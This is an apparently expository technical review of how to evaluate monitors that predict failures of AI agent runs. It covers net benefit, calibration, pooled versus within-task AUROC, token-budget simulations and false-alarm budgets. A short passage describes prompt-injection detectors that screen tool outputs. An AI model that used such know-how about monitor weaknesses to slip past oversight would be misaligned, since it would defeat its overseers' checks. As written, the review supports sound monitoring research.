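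An operator can also use net benefit to choose a setting for one monitor. Wang and colleagues report results for five settings. If a third of runs fail, the 15% setting is best at a p_t of 50%, with a net benefit of 96 per 1,000 runs, compared with 70 at the 5% setting and 68 at the 25% setting. At a p_t of 20%, the 25% setting is best, with a net benefit of 188. At a p_t of 10%, intervening on every run has a net benefit of 260, while the five settings reach at most 210. If a third of runs fail and a review by a person is that small a burden compared with a failure, the operator should have someone review every run.

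### Why a risk threshold needs calibration

The rule "intervene if the risk exceeds p_t" uses the true risk, but the operator has only the monitor's score. A monitor is calibrated if 1% of the runs it scores at 1% fail, 20% of those it scores at 20% fail, and so on. Flores and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is p_t.

Ranking metrics give no information about calibration. Halving every score leaves the AUROC the same but makes every stated risk wrong.

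A monitor calibrated on a benchmark can be badly miscalibrated in use. Suppose 33.4% of runs fail on the benchmark, but only 1% fail in the operator's work. If failed runs and successful runs each keep the same distribution of scores, the true odds of failure at any score are about a fiftieth of the odds the score implies. A score of 50% then means a risk of about 2%, and an operator who intervenes at scores of 1% or higher will intervene on runs with a risk as low as about 0.02%.

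In that case, the operator can correct the scores by multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two base-rate odds. More generally, the operator can refit the scores to recorded outcomes. Another option is to try different thresholds on recorded runs and keep the one with the highest net benefit, which Flores and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe as equivalent to recalibrating. Both methods require recorded failures, which are scarce at a base rate of 0.1%.

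The refitting may have to be repeated for each agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), which examines how predictors transfer to agents not in their training data, reports that conclusions about calibration are unstable across models and benchmarks.

Scoring the same run many times can also make alarms less reliable than the monitor's stated risk implies. Suppose 10% of runs fail, and a hypothetical monitor gives each step either a high or a low score. High scores occur at 10% of the steps in failing runs and 1% of the steps in successful ones. By Bayes' rule, a run with a high score at any given step has a 53% risk of failure, so a monitor that reports 53% is calibrated at each step taken separately. But if runs last 50 steps and the scores at different steps are independent, 99% of failing runs and 39% of successful runs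 get at least one high score. If an operator raises the alarm at the first high score in a run, only 22% of alarms will be correct, because the 53% figure ignores the low scores that came before.

### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is closely related to net benefit.

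Suppose a monitor gives a run a 30% risk and the run fails. Operators with a p_t below 30% would have intervened, and those with a higher p_t would have missed the failure. Count a miss as costing 1 − p_t and a false alarm as costing p_t, which keeps their ratio right. Averaged over all values of p_t from 0 to 1, the cost of this run is 0.7²/2, or half its squared error. The same holds for a run that succeeds. The Brier score is therefore twice the average cost of mistakes over all operators, if their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 in their main text, but the proof in their appendix has it. It makes no difference to which monitor wins.)

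The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whichever monitor is being scored, whereas Hand argues that AUROC's weighting depends on the monitor. But when failures are rare, most of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds too high to be relevant, since only 1% of it is on thresholds below 1%. Suppose that monitors A and B both give calibrated risk estimates. Compared with predicting the base rate for every run, A improves the Brier score by 1.5% and B improves it by 17%. An operator with a p_t of 0.5% would be wrong to choose B on that evidence.

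The log loss penalises a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of p_t instead, so thresholds between 0.1% and 1% count about as much as those between 1% and 9%. This suits rare failures better, though it still includes thresholds that no operator would use.

Assel and colleagues made this complaint about the Brier score in medicine in 2017. Flores and colleagues reply that the average can be limited to a plausible range of thresholds. To calculate their bounded Brier score, they move any stated risk outside the range to its nearest end, compute the squared errors, and subtract what perfect predictions would score after the same treatment. For thresholds from 0.1% to 1%, the average loss from mistakes is about 37 per 100,000 runs for A and 50 for B, so A is better over that range. Above 1%, B is better at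 every threshold up to the point where neither is worth using.

They test this on predictions of breast cancer risk, where doctors disagree about whether to offer preventive treatment at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of their four models, tuned for decisions at a 2% threshold, had by far the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Its score averaged over only the thresholds from 1.66% to 3% was the best, 0.000545 against 0.000662. Its AUROC, 0.591, was in the middle of the four, so ranking the models by AUROC would not have singled it out.

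### Scoring the predictions made throughout a run

A failure monitor gives a whole series of predictions per run. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose to grade all of them with what they call the Trajectory Proper Score. At each step t, the monitor states a probability F_t that the run will eventually succeed. Once the outcome Y is known, the evaluator computes

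score = sum over steps of w_t × S(F_t, Y)

where S is an ordinary score for a single forecast, such as the Brier score or log loss with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The weights w_t are positive and fixed in advance. By default they decline steadily, so in a three-step run they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Low confidence in the first step of a failing run then earns more than the same confidence in the last.

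The score is strictly proper, meaning that a monitor gets the best expected score only by outputting the true probability. With squared error, if the true probability of success is q and the monitor outputs f, the expected error is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at f = q. The same holds at every step, so a sum over the steps with positive weights is also strictly proper. The true probability at each step is conditional on everything that has happened in the run so far, so the hypothetical monitor with high and low scores would lose points for ignoring the earlier steps.

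Simpler scoring methods can reward inaccurate or uninformative predictions. If an evaluator averages a run's predictions, or takes their minimum, before applying the Brier score, a monitor can score better by reporting inaccurate probabilities. Expected calibration error, another common measure, groups predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of successes. A monitor that gives every run the overall success rate gets a perfect result, even though its predictions are useless for deciding which run to stop.

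Raghu and colleagues tested the effect of recalibration on 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents. The model stated its own confidence at each step, nearly always as 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They recalibrated these numbers by fitting a logistic curve to the outcomes. AUROC fell by only 0.010, but the trajectory score with log loss rose by 5.67. The raw confidences scored 5.66 below a constant forecast of the base rate, and the recalibrated ones scored 0.008 above it.

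Much of the jump probably comes from log loss, which has no upper limit on the penalty for being almost certain that a run will succeed when it then fails. The second comparison seems more informative for an operator. Once the probabilities were on the right scale, the model's confidence was hardly better than knowing the base rate.

Some runs hit a step limit before anyone knows the outcome. Raghu and colleagues score these runs by averaging the scores for success and failure, weighted by the chance that the run would have succeeded. When nobody has estimated that chance, they score the run as a failure. On WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark, adding 145 such runs to 163 finished ones raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657, though the predictions didn't change. The method assumes that the stop had nothing to do with how the run was going, so it doesn't cover runs that a monitor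 stopped because they looked likely to fail.

The trajectory score is a good test of whether the stated risks can be trusted. It doesn't replace net benefit, because it averages over thresholds and steps, while an operator has one threshold and usually acts only once on a run.

### What researchers report and what they should report

Flores and colleagues used a language model to check which metrics appear in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At each of these conferences, more than half of the papers with binary classifiers reported it. AUROC was second at both and first at CHIL, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss.

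They recommend choosing the metric by asking whether decisions are independent of each other and whether the threshold is known:

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of cases to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the top K cases |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably over a bounded range | AUROC or AUPRC |

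They think most real uses belong in the bottom left cell, whose metrics are the least used. Some of those papers may still have chosen well, since a paper that introduces a new training method may have no operator in mind. But the reasoning behind the table seems right for failure monitors, with one reservation about its bottom right cell. An operator whose reviewers can handle between 100 and 500 of 100,000 runs should average the monitor's performance over that range only, not over the whole ROC curve.

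### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Engineers who build monitors for cars and drones have a related set of measures. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, consider a system that acts on what a machine-learning model recognises in camera images, with a monitor that raises an alarm when the model seems to be wrong. They give each situation two values, one for how safe the outcome is and one for how far the system gets with its task. Then they define:

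- **Safety gain:** the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it.
- **Residual hazard:** the average safety with a perfect model minus the average safety with the monitored one.
- **Availability cost:** the average task progress without the monitor minus the average with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest scoring, each missed error reduces safety by one unit and each false alarm reduces progress by one unit. Safety gain is then π × TPR and availability cost is (1 − π) × FPR. For monitor A, these would be 90 and 4,995 per 100,000 runs. Net benefit is safety gain − [availability cost × p_t/(1 − p_t)].

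Guerin and colleagues report safety gain and availability cost separately, which avoids having to choose p_t but can leave it unclear which of two monitors is better. On images with altered lighting, one of their monitors had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, and another had a gain of 0.074 and a cost of 0.154, so neither was better on both measures. However, the first has the higher net benefit at every p_t at which either is better than having no monitor.

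Their paper's larger contribution is to measure safety and progress in the whole system. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars in 53 simulations, most of them with some fault in the camera image. The car stopped when the monitor raised an alarm. When graded on whether its alarms matched the model's errors, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. But measured by what happened to the car, it prevented half the accidents and lost 80% of the driving time. A stop ended the drive, so one early false alarm could lose all the remaining time. This rule is harsh, but an operator who ends a run at the first alarm is applying the same rule.

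In a test on emergency drone landings, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when graded on single landing zones, but about a third when graded on where the drone came down. When the monitor rejected a safe zone, sometimes no other safe option was left. A false alarm in that situation reduces safety as well as progress, and the monitor can even make landings less safe overall.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to camera-based aircraft landing. Without a monitor, the model made errors on about 20% of images. All the monitors together rejected about half the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If the 20% and the 0.3 are both shares of all images, the system lost about three good images for every error it caught. That trade is worthwhile only if p_t is below about 25%.

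### When costs are unknown, unequal or limited by people

An operator rarely needs the exact value of p_t, although the most common objection to this method is that nobody knows it. To choose between A and B, they only need to know whether a missed failure is worse than about 122 false alarms. If one monitor's curve is highest over the whole plausible range of p_t, that monitor is the better choice. If the curves cross within the range, the bounded Brier score gives an average over it. Using accuracy or TPR minus FPR instead of stating a range still commits the operator to a particular p_t. Not knowing p_t is a bigger problem when the plausible range is very wide, as it may be for failures that have never happened, because the evidence may then not favour either monitor.

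Costs also vary between users. Suppose a failure costs two teams $500 each, but a review costs the first team $0.50 and the second $10, so their thresholds are 0.1% and 2%. Over 100,000 runs per team, monitor A saves the first team about $42,500 and loses the second about $5,900. Monitor B saves the first about $24,900 and the second about $23,500. If both teams must use the same monitor, B is better, saving about $48,400 in total compared with $36,600 for A. If each team can choose, the first does better with A and the second with B, and together they save about $66,000, which a single average for each monitor would not show.

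Adding the teams' net benefits directly would be a mistake, because each is measured in units of the gain from one true alarm, and that gain differs between teams. Flores and colleagues make this criticism of averaging decision curves. Converting to money first, as here, avoids the problem. Averaging the cost of mistakes also avoids it, provided that a failure costs every user the same.

Failures differ in severity even for a single user. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that mistakes a speed limit of 30 for a limit of 20, which is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a limit of 30. The difference in severity is at least as large between a coding agent that wastes an hour and one that deletes a database. The operator can weight each true alarm by the damage it prevents, or give each kind of failure its own p_t. Both methods require recorded failures of each kind.

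Limited review capacity breaks the assumption that alarms are independent. If reviewers can handle only 500 alarms, each alarm beyond that can be reviewed only in place of another. A raises 5,085 alarms that all have the same score, so reviewers would have to pick 500 at random and would find about 9 failures. They could review all 150 of B's alarms and would find 50. An operator with a p_t of 0.5% would prefer A if review capacity were unlimited, but should choose B under this limit. A would find as many failures as B only if people reviewed about 2,800 of its alarms. Precision among the top K alarms is the right measure here, and Flores and colleagues show that for a fixed K it ranks monitors in the same order as net benefit.

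Alarm fatigue is harder to include because the formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but people who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may start to dismiss true ones. An operator can still work out how much fatigue it would take to change the decision. At a p_t of 0.5%, A's lead over B disappears if reviewers dismiss about 17% of A's true alarms and none of B's. The operator can't tell from recorded runs whether reviewers would do this, so someone has to measure it with real reviewers.

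Net benefit also counts the full gain G for every true alarm, which is right only if every intervention on a failing run rescues it. If only half of these interventions did, B's net benefit at a p_t of 1% would drop from 49 to about 24 per 100,000 runs, and A would be worse than no monitor.

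## Recorded runs: telling a failing run from a hard task

In the Django example from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, scoring every run by its task's failure rate (10% or 90%) gives an AUROC of 0.90 overall but only 0.50 within each task.

For some interventions, it is enough to predict failure from the task alone. If an alarm calls a person, it matters little whether the run will fail because the task is hard or because this attempt went wrong. But if an alarm restarts the same agent from scratch, an alarm on the harder task replaces a run that has a 90% chance of failing with another that has the same chance, and wastes the tokens already used. Restarting helps only if the monitor can pick out attempts that are going worse than usual for their task.

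### Splitting pooled AUROC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call one model's attempts at one task a unit. AUROC compares pairs of one failing and one successful run, and they sort these pairs by whether both runs come from the same unit. If w is the share of same-unit pairs, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-unit AUROC

The within-task AUROC is an average over units, weighted by the number of pairs in each. A unit whose runs all fail or all succeed has no pairs, so it doesn't count.

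In the Django example, 18 of the 100 pairs are same-unit pairs, all of them ties. The failure scores higher in 81 of the other 82 pairs, so the cross-unit AUROC is 0.988. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With only two tasks, w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. Suppose there are 500 tasks with ten attempts each, half like the easy Django task and half like the hard one. Each task has 9 same-unit pairs, which makes 4,500 in total. But any of the 2,500 failures can be paired with any of the 2,500 successes, which makes 6.25 million pairs, so w is 0.07%. One of the real collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used is the same size, and its w is also 0.07%. That is the highest w in their main data, so they report that over 99.93% of pairs are cross-unit.

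If a monitor on that collection went from guessing to perfect within each task while its cross-unit comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003. In practice, better information about runs would improve the cross-unit comparisons too. But you can't tell from pooled AUROC whether a monitor is using that information or only detecting hard tasks.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, made the same split a month earlier for language models solving maths problems. He points out that many studies record only one attempt per problem. In those studies w is zero, so no analysis can recover a within-problem figure from the pooled AUROC.

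### Predictors that see only the task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed public collections in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly:

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Runs that fail | Units with both outcomes | Same-unit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 83% | 22% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 52% | 28% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 58% | 22% | 0.009% |
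| Latent Programming Horizons, Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | not given | 41% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | not given | 35% | not given |

All the collections cover coding except LiveClawBench, which covers assistant tasks in ten domains and has runs from 17 models. The SWE-agent runs come from three Llama-3 models, and the SWE-rebench runs come from Qwen3-Coder-480B.

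The main control is a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model fails the same task in its other attempts. When runs from different tasks are pooled, its AUROC is 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, where it is calculated separately for each model, the median is 0.985. Published AUROCs for monitors are often between 0.85 and 0.94, so a predictor that uses no information from the run itself matches or beats them. Among runs of the same task, the oracle's AUROC is 0.50, which is no better than chance.

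Leaving the current run out of its task's failure rate is right for the pooled figure, because a run's outcome shouldn't help to predict itself, but it distorts the within-task figure. On the harder Django task, each failing run would get a score of 8/9, because eight of the other nine attempts failed, while the one successful run would get 9/9. Every failure would rank below the success, so the AUROC would be 0. Bulut shows that this always happens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid it by using the plain failure rate within tasks.

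The oracle needs earlier attempts at the task, which an operator doesn't have when the task is new. Predictors that use only the issue text and the repository name do much worse, with a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that uses only the task's domain and the benchmark's difficulty tier reaches 0.826. One that uses only the model's identity reaches 0.568, so most of what can be predicted on that benchmark comes from the task.

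Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict success from richer descriptions of the task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.841 for this method on unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 0.786 when it uses the problem statement alone. The second number is the relevant one for an operator, because the full version also uses the correct patch and the tests, which don't exist yet for a new bug.

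Some of that score may come from differences between agents. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) shows that when the data mix strong and weak agents, giving every task the same difficulty still produces an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produces 0.806.

The same problem occurs outside software. On the customer-service tasks of Tau2-Bench, the difficulty oracle had a median AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration. Bulut tested a similar predictor on 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to maths problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.873, even though for most answers it could use only one other attempt at the same problem.

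### What early monitors add

To see what the run itself adds, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on the opening turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, errors, repetition and the variety of tools. They also tested systems built by others. Automata reduces a run to a path through a small set of activity states, and EarlyEval predicts outcomes before runs finish, which is meant to save money on benchmarks. Automata's original code isn't available, so they rebuilt the system from its description and checked that their version closely matched the published result on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799).

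| Predictor | Collection | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | SWE-agent | 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Their own | SWE-rebench | 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Their own | LiveClawBench | first turns | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Automata | SWE-agent | 1 turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.50 |

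EarlyEval reaches most of its pooled score before the run starts. After five steps, its within-task AUROC on SWE-rebench is still between 0.45 and 0.52, depending on the variant. Too little data is unlikely to explain these results, since 1,741 SWE-rebench units have both outcomes.

A model's internal activations might contain warning signs that don't appear in its messages. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on the two Latent Programming Horizons models by replaying the recorded tokens and fitting a simple classifier to the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models. The same activations identified the code repository almost perfectly, so a classifier could do well on pooled data by recognizing the repository. The test on Laguna-XS.2 could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or higher, but not one of 0.53.

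Bulut got a similar result with a more direct comparison. He rebuilt a published type of classifier that reads a model's activations after four tokens of its answer. He used 128 maths problems with 256 recorded answers each. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84, but it was 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough answers of both kinds.

An operator who already has earlier attempts at a task might want to know how much a monitor would add. On LiveClawBench, the failure rate in a unit's other runs predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894. Adding features from the entire current run raised this to 0.923 but didn't improve the Brier score. Those features alone gave 0.726, so the other runs predicted failure better than the full current run did, even though each unit has only about three runs.

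### Later in the run and with weaker agents

The signal gets stronger as a run goes on. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Without that restriction, short runs would drop out and the later figures would describe a different set of runs. Among the runs that reached 20 turns, the figure was 0.653. On the Latent Programming Horizons runs, behavioural features reached 0.656, but only once the run was complete. This fits the design of Wang and colleagues' monitor, which ignores the first 20 steps and was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, though Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't test that monitor.

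Some of the early signal in other papers comes from how they choose the moment of prediction. Cutting each run at 25% of its length uses the final length, which nobody knows while the run is going. Automata scored 0.630 with that cut, but only 0.566 with a cut that kept a similar number of turns and didn't depend on the final length. The final length alone scored 0.614.

The same caution applies to *Last Step Matters* (2026), which studies agents that search the web for hard-to-find answers. Halfway through a run, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.560, and predictions from a second model watching the run had an AUROC of 0.680. By the end, these had risen to 0.933 and 0.806. The direction agrees with the within-task results, but the figures are pooled across tasks, and the halfway point can be identified only after the run ends.

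Failures also seem easier to spot in weaker agents. After ten turns on SWE-agent, within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, AUROC fell as capability rose (a rank correlation of −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The estimates for individual LiveClawBench models are imprecise because the collection has only 1,000 same-unit pairs, or about 59 per model. The models also differ in ways other than capability. If the association holds, monitors work worst on the most capable agents, which operators have most reason to use.

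### How far length and other simple features get

Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, which makes length look like a warning sign. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Across tasks, each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but among different agents' runs on the same task, the successful runs were longer. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fixed both the model and the task, and found that the number of tokens and turns so far predicted failure no better than chance (within-task AUROC 0.50). Yet on pooled data, these counts beat the best classifier using 2,048 activation values at every point they tested.

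Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how well such features do on finished runs. Their agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, handled airline and retail customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of Tau2-Bench. It failed in 596 of 660 runs. These were the results, all from the 660 runs except the figure for phrases that suggest giving up, which comes from a separate set of 165:

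| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of the agent's activations from those in successful runs | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Phrases that suggest giving up | 0.594 |
| Distance of the text from that of successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.433 |

Counting steps therefore worked better than using another language model to judge whether the run had failed, which is a common way to monitor agents. The judging model labeled 99% of runs as failures, and even its finer-grained probabilities didn't rank the runs correctly. Success in τ-bench depends on the final state of a database, and a successful run can end with the same hand-off to a human as a failed one.

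How well run length predicts failure also depends on the kind of task. Its AUROC was 0.740 for airline tasks and 0.456 for retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter. A monitor trained on airline runs to predict failure from length would therefore do slightly worse than chance on retail runs.

The activation score predicted failure in both domains, and its result was still 0.679 after a correction for run length. This is the best evidence here that a monitor can detect more than simple features can. But the result compares runs of different tasks, so it could partly reflect task difficulty. The agent attempted each task four times, so the same data could be used to compare runs within each task. The score also uses the whole run, including the final step, where the agent gave up in many runs.

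Naagarajan and Streif found a similar shortcut in the related problem of naming the step where a run went wrong. On three of their sets of failed runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failures were omissions, where the agent stopped, and the labelling convention treats the step where it gave up as the decisive one. To find failures with a point of no return, they replayed the runs and checked after each step whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of the 596 failures had such a point. For failures of this kind, naming a fixed position did no better than chance.

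This is mildly encouraging for interventions. In the other 530 failures, the goal was still reachable when the agent stopped, so an alarm at any step could have come in time. But this doesn't show whether there was anything to notice before the end.

### Spending a fixed token budget

To study how an operator should use either kind of information, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an operator who has a pool of tasks and a limited number of tokens, and wants to solve as many tasks as possible. At each turn, the operator picks a task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. The tokens used in that run count toward the limit. If the run succeeded, the task leaves the pool. Otherwise, the operator can try it again.

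One policy goes through the tasks in turn. Another ranks them by a different model's success rate on them divided by the average cost of a run. A third, Thompson sampling, estimates each task's success rate, updates the estimate after every attempt, and favours tasks that look likely to be solved at low cost while still trying uncertain ones.

With 2 million tokens on the Qwen3.6 runs, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of 500. Thompson sampling that started from the other model's results solved 162, the fixed ranking solved 167, and a policy that knew each task's true success rate solved 173. The two models found similar tasks difficult, and their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. SWE-agent results were a poor guide to difficulty on SWE-rebench, where Thompson sampling solved 46 tasks when it started from those results and 53 when it didn't.

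These gains would probably be somewhat smaller in real use. Every policy except taking turns had access to each task's average cost, calculated from the complete recordings, so part of the lead may come from choosing cheap tasks.

They then added a monitor that let the operator abort a run after five turns if Automata's score was too high. They tested this on 250 tasks with the Laguna-XS.2 runs, using a threshold tuned on the other 250 tasks. Only the tokens used before a run was aborted counted against the budget. Aborting runs without choosing tasks by difficulty solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling, depending on the budget, and did no better than taking tasks in turn and letting every run finish. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling alone, a difference within the noise.

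To find out how good a monitor must be for aborting runs to help, they replaced Automata with artificial monitors of known quality. Aborting began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.93 with a budget of 5 million tokens, and about 0.84 with 10 million. The early monitors in their tests scored 0.50 to 0.55. If the artificial monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, and helped only at 25 million.

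It makes sense that the result depends on the budget. An operator with few tokens spends them on easy tasks, where there are few failing runs to stop. With more tokens, the operator moves on to harder tasks, where more runs fail.

The threshold of 0.84 to 0.93 applies only to the simulated use of a monitor, in which an alarm's only benefit is the tokens it saves. An alarm that calls a person, restarts the agent with its old edits available, or prevents damage could be worth having at a lower AUROC. The simulated operator can also skip hard tasks. A company whose agent has to answer every customer can't, so the comparison with choosing easier tasks doesn't apply to it. The simulation does show that an operator who can choose tasks should select them by difficulty first, and that the early monitors tested here then add nothing.

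### Decisions about which tasks to attempt

Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for deciding which tasks to give to an agent, and which need a stronger model or a person from the start. Both decisions involve comparing different tasks, and nearly all the pairs in a pooled AUROC are made up of runs from different tasks. A predictor with a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50 may be very useful here, and it can be used before the agent starts.

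Predicting which tasks are too hard for agents could save real money. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that 12.4% of the computation in their data went to 55 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved. An operator couldn't have avoided all of it, because some of these tasks looked easy. Twelve needed only a small change to a single file, and human annotators had rated each at under an hour's work. Ge and colleagues aim to help benchmark designers, who could estimate the difficulty of new tasks without paying $350 to $500 to run an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified.

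When a predictor is used to choose tasks for an agent, its AUROC should be computed separately for each agent. Krsteski and Meyer found that a predictor can score above 0.7 on data that mixes agents by separating strong agents from weak ones, which doesn't help in choosing tasks for a given agent.

### What this leaves open about rare failures

More than half of the runs in the three main collections fail, and 90% fail in Naagarajan and Streif's collection. They write that "no real deployment matches" the similar failure rate in a smaller set of their runs.

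Within-task AUROC is much harder to measure when failures are rare, because it needs tasks with both failed and successful runs. If a task fails with probability q on each of r attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. With ten attempts, this is 9.6% at a failure rate of 1% and about 1% at a rate of 0.1%. The Laguna-XS.2 collection has 203 tasks with both outcomes from 5,000 runs. Finding 203 such tasks would take about 21,000 runs at a failure rate of 1% and about 204,000 at 0.1%, and more if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Most of these tasks would have only one failure.

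We also can't tell from the results above how much task difficulty matters when failures are this rare. If one run in a hundred fails and the failures all come from a few bad tasks, knowing the task is nearly enough to predict them. But if every task has the same 1% risk, knowing the task doesn't help, and a monitor has to rely on the run itself.

There is little evidence on whether rare failures are easier or harder to spot, and it is mixed. Stronger agents fail less often, and on LiveClawBench their failures were harder to predict. But when Bulut looked for a signal within individual maths problems, he found it concentrated in three where the model seldom failed, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of them, the wrong answers were much shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Bulut ran this check after seeing the main results, and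 the model still got about 11% of answers wrong on these problems, so the failures were not very rare.

Saving tokens is a weaker reason to use a monitor when failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail and they are no longer than the others, stopping all of them at the first step saves at most 1% of the tokens. A monitor for rare failures therefore has to prevent harm to be worth using, and none of these recordings include a measure of harm.

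## Recorded runs: performance at a fixed false-alarm budget

An operator who can interrupt at most 5% of good runs needs to know how many failures a monitor catches within that limit. Such a limit is a false-alarm budget, the highest FPR the operator accepts. How high it should be depends on what a false alarm costs. Recorded runs can answer the operator's question if the evaluator does four things in order:

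1. Choose the alarm unit, which is whatever the operator pays for when one alarm goes off: a step, a run or a whole task.
2. Set the threshold on successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
3. Freeze the threshold and the monitor.
4. Apply both to new runs, and measure the TPR, the FPR that actually results and how early the alarms come.

### Steps, runs and tasks

Suppose a monitor scores every step and raises an alarm on 5% of the steps in successful runs. If the steps are independent, a successful run of n steps gets through without an alarm with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the share of successful runs with at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

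| Steps in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs with an alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per run, a monitor would need a per-step rate of about 0.5% for ten-step runs and 0.1% for fifty-step runs.

Real steps are rarely independent. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, the share of ten-step runs with at least one false alarm is 5% if the alarms all fall on the same few runs, and 50% if no two fall on the same run. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the per-step rate is compatible with any run-level rate in this range, and that collecting more steps doesn't narrow it.

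In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured the share of harmless outputs flagged and the share of tasks stopped by detectors of prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants in an agent's data to redirect it. The detectors screen everything the agent's tools return, and flagging one harmless output stops the user's task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 97 tasks produced 339 harmless outputs, about 3.5 each. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged almost the same share of outputs (30.1%) but would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

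The solution is to score each run by its highest step score and set the threshold on those run scores. An alarm goes off somewhere in a run exactly when the run's highest score passes the threshold, so this controls the FPR per run however the steps are related. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents, and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does it for robots. If the false-alarm budget is per task and the agent may retry, the highest score has to be taken across all attempts at the task.

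### How many successful runs a threshold needs

Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent successful runs. The threshold is too low for a 5% budget if more than 5% of future successful runs would score above it. That can happen only if all m runs came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. For the evaluator to be 95% confident, this probability must be at most 0.05, so m must be at least log(0.05)/log(0.95) = 58.4, which means 59 runs. For a budget α and an accepted chance of error δ, the rule is

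m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

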